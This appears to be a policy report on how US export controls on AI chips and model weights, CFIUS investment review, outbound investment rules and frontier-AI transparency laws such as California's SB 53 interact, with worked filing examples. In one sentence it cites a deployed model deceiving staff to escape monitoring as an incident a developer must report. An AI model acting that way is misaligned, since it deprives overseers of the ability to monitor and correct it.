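# Coordinating AI export controls and foreign investment review with transparency duties on frontier AI

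## Export controls, investment review and transparency laws in brief

Governments manage the security risks of advanced artificial intelligence largely through three bodies of law. Export controls limit who abroad may obtain AI hardware, software and know-how. Investment review lets officials examine, and sometimes block, foreign purchases of sensitive companies. Transparency laws require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Different officials run these regimes for different reasons. In the United States, export control and investment review are federal, while the transparency laws come from the states.

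The regimes came into conflict in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign persons on its own staff. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) called the step unprecedented. The department soon relaxed the order, but the episode showed that one government could require a developer to publish information about a model while also restricting access to it.

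### Chips, training compute, weights and remote access

Developers train AI models by running enormous numbers of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, many of them designed by the American company Nvidia. US export rules grade these chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved. An Nvidia H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, or roughly 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic.

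Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. It relates to TPP as distance relates to speed. A training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold that American rule-makers have used more than once, would take 10,000 H100s nearly four months if the chips never idled, and longer in practice. A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them longer, so officials may reach different conclusions about the same company depending on whether they count chips or operations.

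Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights file and suitable chips can run the model, alter it or remove its safety training, and the developer cannot recall the copy. In January 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs civilian export controls, introduced a control on the weights of some advanced models through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The control covered closed-weight models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) gives the threshold as more than 10^26 operations. BIS never enforced the framework. In November 2026 it formally withdrew the framework and removed 4E091, the classification for model weights, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains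 in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Most people who use advanced AI reach the chips and model weights remotely. "Remote access" can mean renting computing power on chips in somebody else's data centre, which is how WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses the term. It can also mean sending questions to a finished model over the internet and receiving answers while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Export law fits both poorly because no object crosses a border. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user.

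That advice left a way round the chip controls. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best chips appeared free to rent time on them in Malaysia, Singapore and neighbouring countries, whose chip imports rose sharply. Since 19 November 2026, a BIS rule has required a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing to such companies. WilmerHale questions whether Congress has given BIS the authority for the whole rule.

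Executive Order 14434, which President Trump issued on 29 September 2026, directs agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" where they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order, which the Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, applies to correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents, and agencies need not rewrite earlier regulations. Researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical machine that surpasses people in every field, but the order applies the term to whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence, as Business Today reported in *'AI is like fake news'*. BIS therefore describes the software that ranks products in an online shop as an "SI tool" in its November chip rule. From here on, "AI" covers both terms.

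### Export controls

BIS draws its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which is meant to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential. The act covers "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military applications. BIS lists these items on the Commerce Control List, and whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the reason for the control and the destination, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The controls still apply to an item after it leaves the United States, and also cover foreign-made goods that contain more than a small share of American content.

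The Bureau of Industry and Security treats any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States as an export. It also counts the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country, which lawyers call a deemed export. An engineer in California may therefore need a licence to show restricted chip designs to a colleague with a foreign passport.

A distributor that wants to send Nvidia H200 chips to an internet company in Shanghai needs a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The chips are classified as 3A090, for advanced AI chips, and China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Until January 2026 BIS would have presumed against granting the licence. Since then it has considered such applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth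 is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. BIS (2026) chose these limits to admit the H200 and its nearest rival. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips before export. BIS can then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions.

BIS can also act against particular companies without writing a general rule. It can send a company an is-informed letter requiring a licence for named items, as Commerce did with Anthropic. The Entity List names foreign organisations to which exporters may not send specified items without a licence. In late November Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and major Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

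### Investment review

An adversary that cannot buy a technology may try to buy a stake in the company that makes it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) judges that risk. The Treasury chairs it, and its other permanent members include the departments of State, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. By law, it considers only a transaction's effect on national security.

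CFIUS may have jurisdiction when a foreign fund agrees to buy 6 per cent of an American AI company and appoint a director, even though the fund would not control the company. According to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), CFIUS covers takeovers and also smaller investments in businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, if the investor gains certain access or decision-making rights. Whether the AI company counts as a critical technology business depends largely on whether its products are subject to export controls.

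Filing with CFIUS is usually voluntary, but it is mandatory for some investments in critical technology, and CFIUS can review deals that nobody has filed. The parties may submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a review of up to 45 days, followed if necessary by an investigation of up to 45 more. The committee may then refer the deal to the President, who has 15 days to decide. CFIUS can clear the fund's purchase or require a mitigation agreement, whose binding conditions might bar the fund from technical information, restrict its contact with engineers and place a government-approved security officer in the company. Only the President can prohibit the deal or order the fund to sell.

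CFIUS reviews rarely end in prohibition. The committee handled 347 transactions in 2025, 166 of them involving critical technology companies, according to National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report*. The President blocked two of the deals notified that year. But formal orders understate the committee's influence. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* records another seven cases in which the parties abandoned the deal after the committee found no adequate safeguards or offered terms they would not accept.

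Since January 2025 the US Treasury has also regulated outbound investment. Its rule requires Americans to report some investments in China-linked companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and bans others, as A&O Shearman's *Navigating the evolving U.S. national security investment landscape* (2026) describes. Investors must determine for themselves whether a deal is reportable or banned. In October 2026 the Treasury proposed to drop the graded tests for AI and ban covered investment in any company within the rule's reach that develops any AI system. Holland & Knight's *No Quantum Of Solace* (2026) analyses the proposal. China also screens deals, and blocked one between the American company Meta and the AI start-up Manus.

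### Transparency laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the American example of a transparency law, and the European Union's AI Act puts comparable duties on the makers of general-purpose models. SB 53 applies to companies that train a very large model, again one above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Developers must publish certain documents and report certain events, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty if they fail to. They do not have to apply for approval before releasing a model.

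If a developer finds one of its deployed models deceiving staff to escape monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, the developer has 15 days to report this to California's Office of Emergency Services. The office can then compare the event with others, but the report does not give it the power to switch the model off.

Transparency laws guard against harm from a developer's own product, whether the product malfunctions, a customer misuses it, or the developer neglects precautions because its rivals do. The duties do not depend on anyone's nationality, so a developer that sold only to Americans would owe the same reports.

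Congress has not enacted a federal counterpart. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, was under revision in November 2026. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) relay a report that the new version would expand incident reporting and override only less strict state laws. The bill's Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.

### Withholding, disclosure and three audiences

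Export and investment officials protect the public by restricting who can obtain certain goods, technology and businesses, and they keep most of their files confidential. CFIUS must keep secret what the parties tell it, including the fact that they have filed. The public also sees little of export licensing. It learned in November, when the chair of a House committee released the records, that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 AI chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had shipped by that date.

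Transparency laws, by contrast, work by making information public. A published safety plan is useful because customers, researchers and journalists can hold the company to it. But adversaries can read it too, and a detailed account of how a developer protects its model weights would help someone steal them. US export rules also generally do not apply to information that is already public, so a carelessly drafted disclosure duty could release technology that licensing officers are trying to contain.

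The contrast is weaker in practice because SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive passages from what they publish and exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Some filings under a transparency law are therefore secret, so it matters a good deal who receives each piece of information.

Public disclosure reaches everyone, including foreign intelligence services, while disclosure to one government may reach only the office that receives the filing. An incident report filed in Sacramento, for example, does not go to BIS in Washington. Voluntary arrangements can be just as narrow. A June 2026 executive order encourages developers to give the US government and certain infrastructure operators 30 days' access to advanced models before release, as Washington Technology reported in *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).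 The arrangement does not provide for sharing the models' test results with the public or allies.

A company may have to file separately with several governments, as a developer operating in both California and Europe may. Or one government may pass a company's filing on to another. The company then no longer chooses who reads it, and the promise of confidentiality it relied on may not bind the new recipient. If the filing contains controlled technology, sending it abroad is also an export and needs some form of authorisation.

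Much of the argument about joining these regimes is mistaken about who can see a report. People who object that incident reporting would reveal secrets to China usually assume the reports would be published, when the proposal may be for a confidential filing with a single agency. Advocates make the opposite mistake when they point out that developers already report incidents, as though every office could see a report filed with one.

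### Four steps of coordination

"Coordinating" the regimes can mean four things, each more ambitious than the last.

Common definitions are the most modest form of coordination. Agencies would use the same terms and thresholds for a chip, a model or a developer without exchanging any files. The Treasury already does some of this. Holland & Knight notes that the Treasury's proposed outbound rule uses a memory-chip threshold aligned with BIS's 3A090 classification. Shared terms spare companies from classifying one product several times, but they can be wrong for one of the regimes that use them. The Treasury proposes to abandon compute thresholds for AI because it thinks no single measure now identifies the advanced models, while SB 53 depends on a compute threshold.

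Agencies within one government can share information through bodies such as CFIUS, where the Commerce Department can tell the other members what export law already covers. This affects outcomes because the committee may clear a deal if other laws adequately address the risk. Agencies with access to the same facts can still disagree, though. BIS announced that its November chip rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, wording that WilmerHale reads as a sign of a split over whether to issue it. Sharing with state offices is harder still, because California's emergency officials do not belong to any federal committee.

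If governments shared information, an ally could learn of a suspicious buyer or a dangerous model before encountering it at home. Existing work has mostly gone into building parallel systems. CFIUS reports that in 2025 the Treasury encouraged partners to set up their own investment screening and, for the first time, helped secure investment security commitments in trade agreements with certain countries. A commitment to screen investors does not oblige either side to share its files. To do that, each government would have to trust the other not to leak them or use them to help its own industry, and the two may disagree about who the adversary is.

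The most demanding step is to make a licence or clearance conditional on disclosure. Officials already require information in exchange for permission in a limited way. CFIUS mitigation agreements can require regular reports, audits and inspections, and the November chip rule exempts some sales to American-owned companies from a licence if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. That information goes to the government in confidence and concerns customers, hardware and compliance. A licence that depended on a developer's safety disclosures would go further. Companies that want to sell abroad would have a strong reason to comply, but the legal basis is less certain. The Export Control Reform Act forbids the government to charge a fee in connection with a licence, and the Congressional Research Service finds it debatable whether the 25 per cent tariff that accompanied the H200 policy respects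 that ban. A disclosure condition raises no money, so the ban would probably not apply. A developer could still argue that Congress gave BIS its licensing power to limit foreign military strength, not to regulate the safety of models sold at home.

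## How an export classification decides whether an investment is reviewed

American law already links export controls to investment review. When BIS adds a product to the Commerce Control List, the company that makes it may become a critical technology business, and some foreign investors must then report to CFIUS before they buy a stake. CFIUS relies on the export lists as the "most reliable and accurate means of identifying critical technologies". Officials therefore don't have to keep two lists, but an export official can change the reach of investment review by editing a classification. Whether the filing rule covers companies that train AI models has changed more than once since January 2025, although the Treasury last amended the rule in September 2020.

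Before that amendment, a filing was mandatory only if the American company's technology served one of 27 industries, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Foreign Investment Declaration for Critical Technologies to Be Based on Export Licensing* explains. The Treasury replaced the industry list with a test based on export licensing but left one of the old worked examples in the regulations, which could lead an investor today to conclude wrongly that no filing is due.

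### The filing test

The test starts with whether the American company is a "TID U.S. business" (the letters stand for technology, infrastructure and data). The regulations use this term for a company that deals in critical technology, runs certain critical infrastructure or holds sensitive personal data. *Critical technologies*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), defines critical technology to include weapons on the US Munitions List, certain nuclear equipment and dangerous pathogens.

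Two other parts of the definition matter for AI. One covers items on the Commerce Control List that BIS controls under multilateral agreements, for regional stability, or to prevent covert listening. The other covers "emerging and foundational technologies" that the government controls under section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act. An item that BIS lists only for another reason, such as counter-terrorism, does not make its producer a critical technology business.

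The parties then look at what the investor gets. An investor has control if it can decide important matters for the company, whether or not it uses that power, and the regulations set no fixed shareholding for this. CFIUS also covers a non-controlling investment in a TID business, whatever the size of the stake, if the investor gains a board seat, the right to observe board meetings, access to non-public technical information or a say in decisions about the technology beyond voting its shares. In an example in eCFR's *Mandatory declarations*, an investor buys 4 per cent with an observer's right, and the deal counts as a covered investment. A fund that bought 8 per cent without any of these rights would usually not be covered.

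To find out whether they must file, the parties ask whether the American company would need a US licence to export its critical technology to the investor as the end user, even if no such export is planned. A company or fund counts as belonging to the country where it has its principal place of business, and an individual to each country of which he or she is a national. The parties ask the same question about anyone who holds 25 per cent or more of the voting interest in the investor. A European company that could receive the technology without a licence might therefore still have to file because a shareholder from a third country holds a quarter of its voting interest. The need for a licence is enough to require a filing, even if BIS would grant the licence.

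Export law waives the licence requirement for many shipments through "licence exceptions", but only three count under the CFIUS test: those for certain unrestricted technology and software, for some encryption products, and for exports to close allies under Strategic Trade Authorization. If an exporter could use one of these for every critical technology and every relevant person, the investor does not have to file. The exporter must also have met any conditions that apply before shipment, even though the test involves no actual shipment.

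Other exemptions depend on who the investor is. Qualifying investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from the licence-based filing duty, and their non-controlling stakes fall outside CFIUS review. Funds under exclusive American management are exempt from mandatory filing if their foreign partners take no part in decisions and have no access to technical information. A foreign partner who receives technical information may have to file separately, because the fund's exemption does not cover that partner's own interest.

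Parties who must file submit a declaration or a full notice at least 30 days before they complete the deal. They assess whether the company has critical technology as of the date they sign a binding agreement or, if earlier, take one of a few equivalent steps, so a product that the government lists between signing and completion does not create a duty to file. The parties may complete early if CFIUS clears the deal or tells them that it cannot reach a conclusion on the declaration. A party that fails to file risks a penalty of up to $5 million or the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

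### Investors that belong to governments

A separate rule, which does not involve export licences, applies to investors backed by a foreign government. The parties must file if the governments of a single foreign state hold at least 49 per cent of the investor and the investor acquires at least 25 per cent of a TID business. For a fund run by a general partner, the 49 per cent refers to the government's share of the general partner, so a sovereign wealth fund's investment does not count toward it if the sovereign wealth fund only puts money into someone else's fund.

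The government rule applies only to stakes of at least 25 per cent, so a state-owned fund that takes 8 per cent and an observer seat would have to file only if the licence test required it, however sensitive the target. But the government rule also covers companies that the licence test does not. A state-owned investor buying 30 per cent of a business with sensitive data on millions of Americans must file even if the business makes nothing that BIS controls.

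### Eight per cent and an observer seat

Suppose a privately owned fund based in Singapore agrees on 1 December 2026 to pay $400 million for 8 per cent of an American AI chip designer. The fund will also send an observer to the designer's board meetings. The parties want to complete the deal on 15 January 2027.

The observer seat makes this a covered investment. The designer's best chips fall under 3A090, which BIS controls through its regional stability rules, so the designer is a critical technology business. Since 19 November, BIS has also required a licence to send those chips and the related technology to Singapore. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) lists Singapore alongside Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The exception for buyers with headquarters in the United States does not cover the fund. The parties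 must therefore file by 16 December.

The parties would be unwise to wait until 16 December to file. In 2025, CFIUS took an average of about seven days to accept a declaration and another 30 to act on it, according to National Law Review. At that pace, a declaration filed on 16 December would get an answer around 22 January, a week after the planned completion. The filing rule does not seem to forbid the parties from completing once 30 days have passed, but if they did, the President could later order the fund to sell.

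BIS's new country list leaves out Japan, so the 3A090 chips alone would not require a fund based in Tokyo to file with CFIUS. CFIUS could still review the purchase, and the designer might hold other technology that needs a licence for Japan, which could make filing mandatory. But for these chips, whether an investor must file depends on how BIS treats its home country.

Suppose the Singapore fund takes the same 8 per cent stake and observer seat in a frontier developer that keeps its weights private and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The result depends on when the parties sign.

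| Target and date of signing | Critical technology? | Licence needed for the Singapore fund? | Mandatory filing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer, 1 December 2026 | Yes, under 3A090 | Yes | Yes |
| Frontier developer, 1 March 2026 | Yes on paper, under 4E091 | Yes on paper, though BIS had said it would not enforce the rule | Probably (inference) |
| Anthropic, 20 June 2026 | Arguably, under the June order as well as 4E091 | Yes, as for every foreign person | Probably (inference) |
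| Frontier developer, 1 December 2026 | No, as far as the weights are concerned | No | No, unless the developer has other controlled technology (inference) |

While 4E091 was on the list, its licence requirement for model weights applied to every destination. BIS placed the requirement in its regional stability rules, as Hogan Lovells notes, and CFIUS treats items that BIS controls for regional stability as critical technology. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, lists 18 foreign destinations, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, for which BIS would presume in favour of granting a licence. It would presume against granting one for all others, including Singapore. The favourable presumption would not have helped a Japanese investor in a frontier developer, because the CFIUS test depends on whether a licence is required. BIS had also created a licence exception,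 Artificial Intelligence Authorization, for some recipients in friendly countries, but it is not one of the three exceptions that the CFIUS rule recognises.

Read literally, the rules required almost any foreign fund taking a board or observer seat in such a developer to file. That is an inference from the two sets of rules, and an investor could dispute it. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework containing 4E091, so the investor could argue that no licence "would be required" for an export that BIS had promised to ignore. The opposing argument is that BIS had not repealed the requirement, and that CFIUS never made the same promise about its own rule. With a penalty as large as the investment at stake, a cautious lawyer would probably have advised the fund to file.

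The control also left out developers that publish their weights. The Singapore fund could have bought the same rights in an open-weight developer, even one with equally capable models, and 4E091 would not have required a filing. This made sense for export control, since a licence cannot protect weights that anyone can download, but it makes less sense for investment review, because an investor might still learn about unreleased models and training methods.

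Code 4E091 was still on the list when Commerce restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June 2026. The order added another possible route to a mandatory filing, for Anthropic alone. Mayer Brown reports that Commerce cited the provision of section 1758 that allows interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies, and CFIUS's definition of critical technology covers what the government controls under that section. The licence requirement covered any foreign person "wherever located", according to the text quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, so an investor's home country would have made no difference.

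It follows, again by inference, that a foreign fund agreeing on 20 June to buy 8 per cent of Anthropic and take an observer seat had to file with CFIUS. This depends on Commerce having properly used section 1758, which provides for an interagency process to identify emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the letter to Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). If the models never became emerging technologies in the way the law provides, they arguably did not become critical technologies either.

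Commerce's other legal ground, a rule that lets BIS require a licence when an export might reach a foreign military intelligence service, would not have helped CFIUS. The rule concerns how people may use an item and who may receive it, but does not place the item on the control list, so by itself it would not make Anthropic a critical technology business.

Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but their effect on investors may have lasted longer. The parties judge critical technology on the date of signing, so a deal signed on 20 June for completion in September could have remained a critical technology deal after the order had gone. But the regulations do not fix a date for deciding whether the investor would need a licence. If the parties may decide this on the day they file, the duty could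 have disappeared with the order, although 4E091 would still have raised the same doubt.

Within a week, members of Congress warned in a letter (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) that the order could set a precedent with significant consequences for investors and developers throughout the AI sector. Their concern was the precedent for export control, but the link to CFIUS adds a practical difficulty, because a private letter to one company can change the legal duties of investors who have never seen it.

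Holland & Knight describes the rule that removed 4E091 as containing no replacement for it, so after 19 November 2026 a frontier developer's weights no longer make it a critical technology business. The Singapore fund can then take its 8 per cent stake and observer seat without filing, provided the developer has no other technology that needs a licence for Singapore.

Many frontier developers may have some export-controlled technology. A developer that designs its own AI chips could hold 3A090 technology, and the Singapore fund would then have to file because of the chips. The result would be odd, because an investor would have to report a stake in a developer that designs chips but could buy the same stake in a rival that rents them without reporting it, even if the rival had the more dangerous model.

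CFIUS can still review some of these deals. A developer with a popular chatbot may hold health or financial information on more than a million people, and that data could make it a TID business. CFIUS could then review the 8 per cent stake if it found out about it. If the developer had no critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive data, CFIUS could not review a fund's 8 per cent stake and observer seat unless the fund's rights amounted to control.

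It is hard to tell whether anyone weighed this when BIS removed the code. BIS deleted it in a rule about chips and remote computing, along with most of the framework it had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier. The Treasury had directed the writing of that rule, so its officials had the chance to consider the effect on CFIUS. As a simple safeguard, before adding or removing a classification, BIS could tell the other CFIUS members which kinds of company would enter or leave mandatory review.

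### What CFIUS learns about a company

A declaration, generally about five pages long, names the parties and gives the structure and value of the deal, the rights the investor will receive and the planned completion date. The parties also identify the investor's owners, including any government, and describe the American company's products, critical technologies and government contracts. In a full notice, which is much more detailed, they add export classifications for the company's products, personal details of the investor's directors and major owners, the investor's plans for the business and a description of how the company protects its computer systems.

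For the Singapore fund's purchase, CFIUS would learn who is behind the fund and which chips fall under 3A090. If the target were a frontier developer, officials would learn little about what its models can do, because the standard filing would not include results of tests for dangerous capabilities or a list of safety incidents. CFIUS can request this information during its review, but officials have to know enough to ask for it.

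A mitigation agreement gives the government information for as long as it lasts. Besides the usual reports, audits and inspections, CFIUS can require a company to report actual or suspected violations. Some companies must also tell the government before they move data to a new location, allow foreign visitors or give the investor a larger stake. Depending on the risk, officials may keep in regular contact with a company's security staff and outside monitors. Suppose CFIUS let the Singapore fund keep its observer seat on condition that the observer never saw chip designs. The designer might report each year on who had opened the design files, and an auditor might check the access records.

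An agreement with CFIUS is closer to the continuous oversight that transparency laws aim for than anything in a declaration. However, CFIUS may impose conditions only to address a risk that arises from the transaction. An agreement can require a developer to keep a foreign investor away from its weights, but it would be hard to justify making the developer report a model's deceptive behaviour when the investor had nothing to do with it. A developer with no foreign investor has no such agreement.

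### The caseload in 2025

CFIUS handled 347 filings in 2025, of which 207 were full notices and 140 were declarations. Mondaq reports that 51 of the declarations were mandatory. There were fewer deals than filings, because parties often file a notice after a declaration fails or withdraw a notice and file again. National Law Review estimates that the filings represent about 274 distinct transactions.

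Most of the buyers in the 166 critical technology cases came from friendly countries. Japanese investors accounted for 20 cases, French investors for 16, Israeli investors for 15 and Chinese investors for eight. The Chinese figure may understate Chinese interest, because a buyer who expects a refusal may never make an offer, and one who hides their involvement by buying through a company elsewhere would be counted under another country.

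Declarations have become a less reliable way to get a quick answer. CFIUS cleared 66 per cent of them in 2025, down from 78 per cent a year earlier, and asked for a full notice in 36 cases. Lapses in government funding also paused review deadlines for more than 120 days in total. A fund planning to complete a deal six weeks after signing could have had to wait several months.

CFIUS cleared 15 deals under new mitigation agreements, or about 7 per cent of notices. National Law Review gives this figure for notices with new conditions, while Mondaq gives 25. The CFIUS report shows that the higher figure also includes two abandoned deals for which CFIUS signed agreements, five other abandoned deals for which it set conditions, and three deals for which it put temporary measures in place during its review.

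That share was 23 per cent in 2022. The decline partly reflects the America First Investment Policy, a presidential memorandum of February 2025. According to A&O Shearman's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report*, the policy favours agreements made up of concrete actions that a company can finish within a set time over open-ended obligations. Companies have good reason to welcome this, since some agreements have tied them to audits and reports for many years. But companies stop reporting when an agreement ends, so if officials hope to use CFIUS as a source of information about AI developers, they are working against the direction of policy.

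At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and sets of conditions. Its agencies made 40 site visits that year, about one for every six agreements, down from 79 in 2024. The funding lapses may explain some of the decline. During the visits, the agencies interviewed staff, examined records and checked who could enter buildings and computer systems, but CFIUS still relied mainly on what companies and their auditors reported.

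CFIUS also looks for deals that nobody has filed. In 2025 it identified thousands of possible cases from sources that included public tips, commercial databases and classified reporting. It investigated 90 of them, opened 62 official inquiries and asked for nine filings. It also made two formal findings that parties had broken the mandatory filing rule. Now that 4E091 is gone, CFIUS will have to rely more on such searches to find small foreign stakes in frontier developers, because fewer investors will be required to file.

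### Known investors and a wider remit

Under the Treasury's Known Investor Program, which began as a pilot in 2025, investors from allied and partner countries give CFIUS detailed information about themselves before they propose a deal, so that officials can review their later transactions faster. Mondaq expects the program to open to the public in the first quarter of 2027, citing Chris Pilkerton, the Treasury official in charge of investment security.

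For the Singapore fund, membership could mean fewer questions about its owners each time it buys a stake. It would not remove the duty to file, judging by the exemptions in the regulations as of August 2026. The program suits investors who buy often, and it gives CFIUS a file it can reuse. But an investor's owners and backers can change within months, so the file's value depends on how soon the investor must report such changes. The program also gathers no new information about the American companies.

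The administration is speeding up friendly investment, but it also wants CFIUS to reach further. In the February 2025 memorandum, President Trump pledged to seek stronger authority over "greenfield" investments, in which a foreign company sets up a new business instead of buying into an existing one. A Chinese AI company that opened a laboratory in California and hired American engineers could gain much of what it would get from an acquisition. Congress would probably have to change the CFIUS statute to extend this authority, because the statute deals mainly with purchases of existing businesses and some real estate.

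The memorandum also includes a plan to widen the range of emerging and foundational technologies that CFIUS can address. That would matter more for the 8 per cent stake. If the government identified certain AI models as emerging technologies through the section 1758 process, their developers would become critical technology businesses again. Filing would still be mandatory only if a licence was required for the investor's country, so the government would have to revive some export control on models or amend the CFIUS rule to remove that condition.

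By amending the rule, the Treasury could require foreign investors to file whenever they gained a board seat, an observer seat or access to technical information at a frontier developer, and it could define those developers directly. BIS could then decide whether to require a licence for model weights without affecting investment review. The drawback is that companies would face another definition of advanced AI, which the Treasury would have to keep up to date.

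### American money going abroad

The Treasury is removing a definition of advanced AI from its rules on outbound investment. It wrote the current rule, *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies*, to carry out an August 2023 executive order that named China, including Hong Kong and Macau, as the country of concern. The main worry was what American investors may bring besides money, such as introductions to customers, experienced managers and the confidence of other investors.

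The rule sorts Chinese AI companies by how much computing they use and what their systems are for. Americans may not make a covered investment in a company developing a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the model is trained mainly on biological sequence data. The ban also covers systems of any size built exclusively for military, intelligence or mass surveillance use. Below those levels, an investor must notify the Treasury if the company trains a model with more than 10^23 operations or intends it for certain uses, such as cybersecurity or controlling robots.

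An American venture fund may invest in a Chinese start-up that is training a model with 3 × 10^24 operations, but it must notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal. At 2 × 10^25 operations, the same investment is illegal. At 5 × 10^22 operations, the fund does not have to notify the Treasury unless the model's intended use brings it under the rule.

Congress put the program into statute in December 2025 with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act. The Treasury's October 2026 proposal would implement the act and is open for public comment until 7 December. It would replace all these tiers with a flat ban for AI, so investment in the start-up would be prohibited regardless of the number of operations. Notification would still apply to some other technologies.

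The Treasury's main reason is that no single measure identifies advanced models, but computing thresholds have two other problems that support its case. A company can build a strong model with little computing by training it on the answers of a better one, so a small training run may produce a capable system. The American investor also has to find out how many operations a Chinese company used, and usually has little evidence beyond what the company says. A ban on all AI development is far easier to apply.

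The rule is also very broad. Companies that make farm machinery or medical scanners may develop AI systems, and a small model that spots faulty parts on a production line has no obvious military value. American investors would lose those opportunities to Europeans or others, who could supply the same money and advice. The Treasury could answer that companies would describe their work as harmless to avoid a narrow rule, and that an investor cannot easily tell what a start-up will build after taking the money.

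A ban would also cut off most of the information that notifications provide. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026) reports about 100 notifications in the first 21 months for semiconductors and AI together. The Treasury gives no separate figure for AI, so the size of the loss is uncertain. Each notification describes the Chinese company and its technology, the American investor, the value of the deal, any board seats and the end users the investor knows about.

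Export officials would be as interested in some of those details as the Treasury. If several Chinese start-ups reported training runs above 10^24 operations, BIS could ask where they had found the chips. The chips might have been smuggled, or the start-ups might have rented computing power from a data centre abroad. Under a ban, law-abiding investors would walk away, and nobody would have to record what they had learned while considering the deal. Investors willing to break the law would not report themselves.

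This is a good reason to replace the lost information but a weak reason to keep the old tiers. The program was meant to stop investors from helping these companies, and a notification that reaches the Treasury after the deal is complete cannot do that. The notifications are also a poor sample, because they cover only Chinese companies that wanted American money and thought they were below the threshold for a ban. The Treasury could recover some of the lost information by asking American funds for a short confidential report when they turn down a Chinese AI company because of the ban. Investors would object to the extra work, and many would know little about a company they had rejected early. Limiting the reports to deals that had reached a signed term sheet would make them more manageable and more useful.

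## What the chip and remote-computing rules make firms find out and report

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has too few officials to watch every data centre that holds American chips, so it makes the companies that sell and run the chips find out who uses them. The rule in force since 19 November 2026 greatly extends these checks. It is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on chip shipments, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A chip seller must now know something about its customer's customers. BIS receives some of this information every month, but most of it stays in company files until BIS asks for it or somebody applies for a licence.

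### The threshold of 12 million

The rule covers advanced chips, the servers that contain them, and related software and technology. Anyone who sends these items to a data centre anywhere outside the United States needs a licence if they know that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". A restricted company has its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. This includes the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese internet company.

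Aggregate TPP is the sum of the ratings of all the chips. At about 16,000 for each H100, 750 chips reach the threshold of 12 million. A data centre that rents 700 H100s to a Chinese-owned customer provides 11.2 million and stays below the threshold, while one that rents out 800 provides 12.8 million and crosses it. National Law Review uses a more exact rating for the H100, which moves the crossing point to 758 chips, and also gives figures for newer chips.

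| Chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

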